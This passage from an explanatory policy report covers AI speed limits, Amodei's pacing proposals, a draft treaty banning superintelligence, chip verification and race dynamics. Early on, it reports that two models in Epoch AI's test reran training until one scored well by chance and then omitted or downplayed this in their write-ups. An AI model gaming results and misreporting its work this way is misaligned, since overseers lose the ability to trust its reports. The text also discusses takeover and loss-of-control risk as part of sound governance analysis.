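A test by the research group Epoch AI produced much less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

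GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Its version made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their written reasoning includes the point that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

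Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match the human paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test covers a single invention, so it doesn't show how models would do in other areas of research.

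The two studies are compatible, because METR measured the progress of people and AI working together, whereas Epoch AI tested AI on its own. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Legislators therefore still have a chance to limit fully automated research before it exists. The inflated results are another reason for delay, because people need time to check research that AI systems have both done and reported.

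### The five principles of November

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license;
- embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding;
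- pacing of the frontier more generally.

The government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. He would still rather leave those judgements to officials than to the companies.

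The power to block would be a large change. Neither California's law nor the White House accord contains it.

### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is the most original of the five elements. A developer that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit would not restrict other uses of the model during the wait, such as safety research.

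Amodei proposed the waiting period to distinguish routine help from AI, such as writing code that filters training data, from full automation. Officials would only need to know which model did the work and when, and would not have to decide how much AI help is too much.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

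Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each generation of models, so that it completes 3.0 generations a year without a wait. If a wait adds to this time in full, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen each generation to 134 days and lower the rate to 2.7 a year, making progress about a tenth slower. The legal wait would lower the rate to 2.0 if it lasted 60 days and 1.7 if it lasted 90, making progress between 33% and 43% slower.

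The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep running experiments during the wait, using the previous model. If they work at a fraction s of the speed they would reach with the new model, a wait of W days lengthens the generation by only (1 − s) × W days.

METR's figures give a rough idea of s. If Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it, losing all AI help would slow it to 60% of its current speed. The wait takes away only the newest model, so s is probably above 60% now.

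| Length of wait | Generations per year if all work stops | If work continues at 60% speed | If work continues at 90% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

At 90% speed, the 14-day wait would cost a developer less than a day and a half per generation.

The wait would matter more as AI took over more of the research, since people and older models would get less done without the newest one. Shorter generations would also make it matter more. If AI cut the time needed to build a model from 120 days to 30, a 60-day wait that applied in full would triple the new build time to 90 days. A developer that needed each model to build the next could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, however fast the models worked, and at most 26 with a 14-day wait.

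Lifland has estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians and are very uncertain.

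In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during those six weeks, so the run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

A short delay may still be worthwhile. By the break-even formula used earlier for a year's delay, a two-month delay saves lives on average if it lowers a 10% risk of extinction by more than about 0.11 percentage points. How much it lowers the risk depends on what people do in those two months.

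Their most useful work would probably be testing. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A misaligned model could pass its faults on to a successor it helped to train, so evaluators have good reason to examine a model before it is used to train another.

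METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Testing a single model takes less time than studying a whole company's research, as METR did, but two weeks would still leave evaluators little time to investigate a worrying result.

### Writing and checking the rule

A developer could get around a badly written speed limit without breaking it. If the wait applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, the developer could release a series of updates too small to qualify and use each one immediately. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers even small updates, an assumption he calls generous. A law could close this gap by comparing every update with the last model that had completed its wait, so that small improvements added up.

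The starting date is another problem. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but developers save working copies of a model during training. Someone could use one of these copies to work on the next model before the wait began, so the law would have to cover the copies too.

A company might also use the new model indirectly, by having it write training data for a smaller model that then does the research. The law would need to treat any model trained on the new model's output as part of the new model. Some engineering also serves two purposes. Code that makes chips run faster, for example, cuts the cost of serving customers and speeds up the training of the next model. The law would need to specify which kinds of such work it allows.

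Embedded evaluators could check compliance by comparing records of research jobs with records of which model worked on each. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that these evaluators would need stronger rights than METR had. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. A law could let evaluators see such records and report to the regulator without the company's permission.

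### Who should decide the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, has asked who should decide. Each company now decides for itself. Anthropic chose the 14-day figure, judges which of its models advance the frontier, and can end the experiment whenever it likes. The employees who signed the July letter know the technology well, but the public did not choose them.

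Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and argues that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Under his November outline, an agency could lengthen the wait and the government could block a model. This answers part of the objection. But Amodei heads a company that the law would regulate, and he chose the law's five principles and ruled out a pause before the debate began. A legislature could hold hearings on both longer waits and a pause.

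### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. Established companies often benefit from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. If evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

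A law can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as California's does for most of its requirements. The waiting period also works against the leader in some respects, because a company with the strongest model must wait to use it for research while its rivals catch up. Anthropic has one of the strongest models.

Amodei also thinks a federal law should let states pass stricter ones in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would probably want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

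Anthropic still has an interest in the outcome, since a slowdown that binds everyone would also restrain companies that might overtake it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect the measures to cost the company much.

Capture could also happen later, through the evaluators. During the assessment at Anthropic, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Bank regulators face the same problem, and US law generally bars senior examiners from joining a bank they have supervised for a year after they leave the regulator. A law on embedded evaluators could include a similar rule.

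### Whether pacing is enough

Other critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to stay among the leaders and adopt good safety practices, so that rivals will copy those practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that this also draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices now in use are inadequate. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei answers that the example has more force when it comes from the leader.

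Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow the car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants to stop the car. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. With the legal wait, the total would be 360 to 540 days if each wait had its full effect.

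According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano said in a November interview that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. He too called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case depends on how long alignment research will take. He hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doesn't expect that to be enough time for researchers to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Lifland calls a wait of 60 to 90 days "a good first step" but recommends a longer one.

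Lifland would add a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow experiments whether people, an old model or a new one designed them, so it would avoid the main weakness of a waiting period. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know how each company divides its computing power, which METR had planned to check at Anthropic. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This approach relies on capability and alignment tests whose weaknesses are already apparent.

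Even a strict American cap would not bind developers in China. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

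## Banning superintelligence by international agreement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a prohibition. This would go further than a speed limit, which would only slow the approach to superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as another signatory. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

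### Two conditions for lifting the ban

The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. How much these descriptions differ depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions.

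The Statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agree. Governments could appoint a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and reports how confident its authors are in each finding. The panel would need a test, such as nearly all members independently putting the chance of catastrophe below a stated figure. It would also have to decide whether to admit AI company scientists, who know the systems best but would profit from a favourable verdict. On present evidence the panel would not find that scientists agree, since AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

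The word "will" makes the condition stricter than it first appears, because scientists would have to judge companies and governments as well as algorithms. They might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the actual developers, under commercial pressure, would do so.

If superintelligence endangers everyone, public support in one country is not enough, because a majority in the United States cannot consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia. A worldwide referendum is unrealistic, so the nearest practical equivalent is probably a vote in each member state's legislature. Such a vote is slower than an opinion poll, but it follows a debate, and voters can hold legislators responsible for the result.

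### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute released a national American poll with the Statement. Of respondents, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because people who reject unregulated development may be undecided about superintelligence or want companies to build it under supervision.

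The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a later online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026 and weighted to match the 2024 electorate, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. About 69% agreed that superintelligence should stay prohibited until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. About 9% disagreed, and the remaining 22% did neither.

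Sampling error can't explain a gap of 60 points, but the wording may explain part of it. The principle mentions safety but no drawbacks, and few people will say they want an uncontrollable machine. Support would probably be lower if the question also mentioned slower medical research or the chance that China would ignore the ban. Both polls also come from an organisation that campaigns for the ban. The polls are good evidence that American voters are uneasy, but weaker evidence that voters would support a particular treaty after hearing the case against it.

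The February poll accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of principles that the institute and its allies launched on 4 March. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including trade unions, evangelical leaders and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The Declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but it asks for consensus that developers "can" build it safely, where the Statement uses "will". It also opposes AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being switched off. Like the campaign for red lines, it attracts a broad coalition partly because it does not specify numbers, inspectors or penalties.

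### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supply those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. Their draft agreement has 15 articles, each with a commentary and precedents from arms control. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

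The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips and approve training runs day to day. Other states would have a strong reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has an uncertain diplomatic status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

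The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its technical limits without permission is trying to build one. The limits on training therefore do most of the work:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
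| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 120 times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a comparable new one. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

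### From a cap to a number of chips

Inspectors can't see a FLOP, but they can count chips. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at a standard level of precision. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips could finish it in 29 days. At the draft's 2025 prices those chips would cost about $31 million, which is within reach of any government and many companies. Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days for the same number of chips, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

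The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years on the draft's faster assumption. Someone could join 63 clusters of 16 chips in different buildings to get about 1,000 chips, so the draft also counts chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work on the same job.

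A fixed cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, thanks to better algorithms and data. If that continued, the cap would permit more capable models every year, and fewer chips would be enough to build a model equal to today's 10²⁴ FLOP model:

| Years from now | What a legal 10²⁴ FLOP run could match, in today's FLOP | Chips needed to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in 29 days |
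|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 333 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 111 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 37 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

After four years, twelve chips would be enough, fewer than the treaty lets people own unregistered. Regulators could lower the cap each year, but they would soon have to search offices and homes. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the required computation about sevenfold, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. If AI systems doubled the pace of this research, the required computation would fall ninefold each year.

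### Registering chips and checking their use

Scher and colleagues propose that members register every covered cluster within 120 days, listing its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Owners would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere. Companies could keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a larger monitored building and use them remotely.

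New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the production of memory chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

After finding a chip, inspectors would still have to determine whether it was training a new model, which the treaty restricts, or running an old one, which it generally allows. Training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one does, so inspectors could install cables fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. They could also have the operator declare each job, then rerun a sample of those jobs and compare the results. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips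 off.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put simple verification devices in data centres and have both sides build a trusted facility that checks computations without exposing their contents. The main reason to start with hardware, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, is that large computing clusters are necessary for frontier AI and much easier to detect than data or algorithms.

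Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over restriction, deny that AI has a bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They are right about models that anyone can already download, since a treaty cannot recall copies of the weights. Training a new frontier model still takes large numbers of specialised chips, so the uranium comparison is stronger there, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

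The draft is also out of date in one respect. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training and left most use of those models alone. Since then AI has begun to speed up AI research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would have to stop people from using permitted models for prohibited research. Scher and colleagues accept that such use is much harder to check than training.

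### Restrictions on research

If the draft limited only computation, researchers could still make each operation more productive, so it also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing a disease, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

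Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government.

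They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a lasting ban is impossible without it. The efficiency table supports the latter claim. A cap without limits on research might last a few years, but would be very unlikely to last the decades they think alignment may need.

### Inspections, violations and withdrawal

If a member had credible evidence of a secret project, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The procedure borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year, but each inspection would need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

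To make up for this, the two countries would rely on their own satellites and spies, which the draft forbids other members to obstruct. They would also rely on whistleblowers. Members would have to protect anyone who reported a hidden data centre, and offer asylum to that person and their family. An engineer on a secret project might well accept, since a superintelligence would endanger the engineer as much as anyone else.

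A member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain. The Council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state could act alone, even against a country that never joined, if it had credible evidence and its response was necessary and proportionate. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

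The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed how far it allows a country to strike first. A country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliation. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

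A member could withdraw after a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or destroy its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment. A state that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the treaty would then depend on the other members' willingness to use sanctions or force.

### Building the limit into the chips

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also calls for international limits on computation, but with much of the enforcement built into the chips. Many phones already block unapproved software and become useless if stolen, and Aguirre would give AI chips similar features. A chip could confirm its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop when it had used up its licensed number of operations. For example, a chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use up a licence for 3.5 × 10¹⁹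 operations in about a day. A regulator could then stop a dangerous system by not renewing the licence.

He separates developments that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they should manage. A prohibition needs precise definitions and has to be international, because a developer could escape a local ban by moving. Managing general systems is less clear-cut and depends on strong institutions.

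Chip-level controls would need fewer inspectors than the draft treaty and could act within hours. They would also work on models that are already running, which a cap on training doesn't cover. But most chips already in use lack these controls, and a government that physically holds a chip can try to defeat them. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state, so they want inspectors on site until then. The licensing system would also be a target for hackers and governments, because whoever issued the licences could switch off a hospital's AI as well as a rogue laboratory's.

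### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described an alternative called Plan A through a story about the next 14 years. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep training better models, but only in data centres that both governments can audit and within a capability limit that the governments raise together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI progress would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The AI systems would then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

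Plan A would make AI research public, whereas the draft treaty would suppress it. Openness would let outsiders check safety claims and let dozens of companies catch up, so that no single firm or country controlled the most powerful systems. It would also let each government see what the other was learning. To keep the peace, the two governments would arrange their data centres so that each could destroy the other's computing power, which the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction.

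Critics in an online discussion of *AI 2040* object that open research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One would restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, replies that limiting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter measures if there is political will for them. Plan A tries to reduce the danger by slowing algorithmic progress and getting most improvements from more chips, which are harder to copy than ideas.

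Companies could also turn those additional chips to unrestricted AI research at once if the deal collapsed, which is why Tom Davidson, quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls them "dry tinder". A variant that limited the supply of chips and focused less on algorithms would reduce this risk. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds plenty of detail on monitoring and deterrence but almost none on how the two governments would reach decisions. That gap matters most when they have to agree on raising the ceiling, since a government that was behind would gain from refusing.

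Alexander argues against a longer delay because agreements decay. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. A longer delay would also give a hidden project more time to succeed, and cheaper training would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues would rather keep the ban for as long as alignment takes. Before anyone builds superintelligence, they want an alignment field with several years of success, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project. These conditions are more specific than the Statement's, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as success.

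### Hidden data centres

The largest data centres are hard to conceal. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. They also need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier calculation needs 1,000 chips, so agencies might not find it.

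Public researchers also have difficulty tracking computing power. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from satellite images and documents, told 404 Media that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). A site of that size can hold tens of thousands of H100s. Even a clear image of a building may not show who is renting the computers inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using satellite images alongside other checks. Sales records, electricity bills and interviews with cooling engineers can fill some of the gaps.

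Existing chips are the weak point of such an agreement, because some are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Under their plan, clusters above 10,000 chips would be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they expect the smallest to take up to two years. The treaty text allows only 120 days, so many owners could be in breach before anyone found them.

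The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace about 98.5% of all chips, but the world's stock is growing so fast that the remaining 1.5% would be an enormous number. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a participant cites the project's median estimate that a secret Chinese effort could divert chips equal to 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of discovery. If those chips worked together at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 minutes and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days.

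A secret project would still be far smaller than the open ones, and Alexander reports an estimate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That is reassuring under Plan A, in which the open projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, a secret project would not have to catch up with advancing rivals, so the same number of hidden chips would be a larger threat.

### Policing research

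Research is harder to inspect than a data centre, because a new algorithm may exist only in a notebook or a conversation. Scher and colleagues find it encouraging that so few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

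A large government could feasibly watch 5,000 people, but the number of people who can do useful research may be growing. If models can help newcomers with training algorithms as they helped a 16-year-old student with mathematics, a list of experts from 2025 will miss many people who could make the next breakthrough. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask their AI systems, which is far more intrusive than interviewing a former OpenAI engineer.

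The boundary between permitted and prohibited work is also unclear. A biologist who finds a cheaper way to train a protein model may have found a cheaper way to train any model. Under the draft, the biologist would report the discovery through a secure channel, and officials would decide whether to allow publication. Many scientists would avoid the subject. In the United States, the rule would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be secret from the moment someone creates it.

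### Lost benefits

People would give up less under a ban if narrow tools and existing models, both of which the draft allows, could provide most of what they want from AGI. They would still lose whatever new general models could contribute, which could be a great deal over decades.

The earlier break-even calculation for a one-year delay extends to n years. With m the share of people who die in an ordinary year, p the risk of launching now and p′ the risk after the ban, the ban saves lives on average if

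(1 − m)ⁿ × (1 − p′) > 1 − p

Suppose again that success would save everyone then alive from dying, that the starting risk is 10% and that m is 0.75%. A ten-year ban would then save lives overall only if it brought the risk below about 3%. A ban of more than 14 years would lose lives overall even if it removed the risk. If AGI prevented only one death in ten, a ten-year ban would save lives overall if it brought the risk below 9.3%. Counting future generations would justify a much longer ban.

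On the assumptions least favourable to delay, then, a delay of one decade can be defensible, but a delay of several decades is not. This supports Plan A, which also lets people use near-genius systems from the mid-2030s. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan, but he calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", and it should not determine the length of a ban.

### The power of the enforcer

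The draft treaty would give two governments control over a technology that every country uses. The United States and China would appoint the director-general, set the budget and amend the treaty, while other members could only make recommendations. The director-general could tighten the limits for 30 days without anyone's approval. At home, governments would know where the large computers are, what people run on them and where AI researchers work, information that would be useful to an authoritarian ruler.

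Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is far off, the treaty would create surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. An independent court that could hear complaints from researchers and smaller states would also help.

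Under the draft agreement, China and the United States could each veto an official finding of guilt against themselves. These vetoes make the agreement easier to sign. The Baruch Plan, which allowed no such veto, never won Soviet support. But the vetoes also make the agreement harder to enforce, because each country would be restrained mainly by fear of what the other might do.

### Getting there in stages

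Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They therefore describe a possible path in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
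3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Members work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They build superintelligence with the safeguards they have developed.

Arms control has often started with small steps of this kind, and each would leave the two sides better informed even if they never reached the next. But no limit on training applies until stage four. If the first three stages took four years and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would by then permit a model as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The negotiators would have to agree on a much lower cap than they started with, and inspectors would have many more chips to find.

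One advantage of waiting is that visible harm could create the missing political will. Alexander expects political change to come in a crisis and wants a worked-out plan ready by then. The slowest preparations are technical, such as developing tamper-resistant chips, registering large computing clusters and training inspectors. Governments could begin these before agreeing on a ban, and could use them to enforce a speed limit if they never agree on one.

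## Getting rivals to keep to the limits

A speed limit or a ban does little good if a rival ignores it. Many people who run AI companies say they fear a catastrophe, yet they keep building. Some may be exaggerating their fear, but others may be sincere and keep building because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a party that fears catastrophe may still race

Suppose two companies or countries are trying to build superintelligence. Each can race or take more time for safety. The chance of a disaster that ruins both is 5% if neither races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. A lone racer finishes first 90% of the time. If both race or neither does, each is equally likely to finish first. Each side values winning at 100 and losing or disaster at 0. The numbers are invented to illustrate the choice.

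If its rival holds back, a party that also holds back can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100, or 47.5. By racing it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100, or 72. The same method gives the other two results:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 47.5 | 8 |
| Race | 72 | 35 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 35 each, when they could have had 47.5.

Greater fear of disaster doesn't necessarily change this. A party that expects its rival to race should race too unless it thinks the risk of disaster when both race is above 84%, because holding back while the rival races is worth only 8. If it were sure its rival would hold back, it would also hold back once it thought the risk of disaster from racing alone was above 47%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the political version of this problem, in which officials accept a double-digit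 risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. A race also leaves less time for alignment research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

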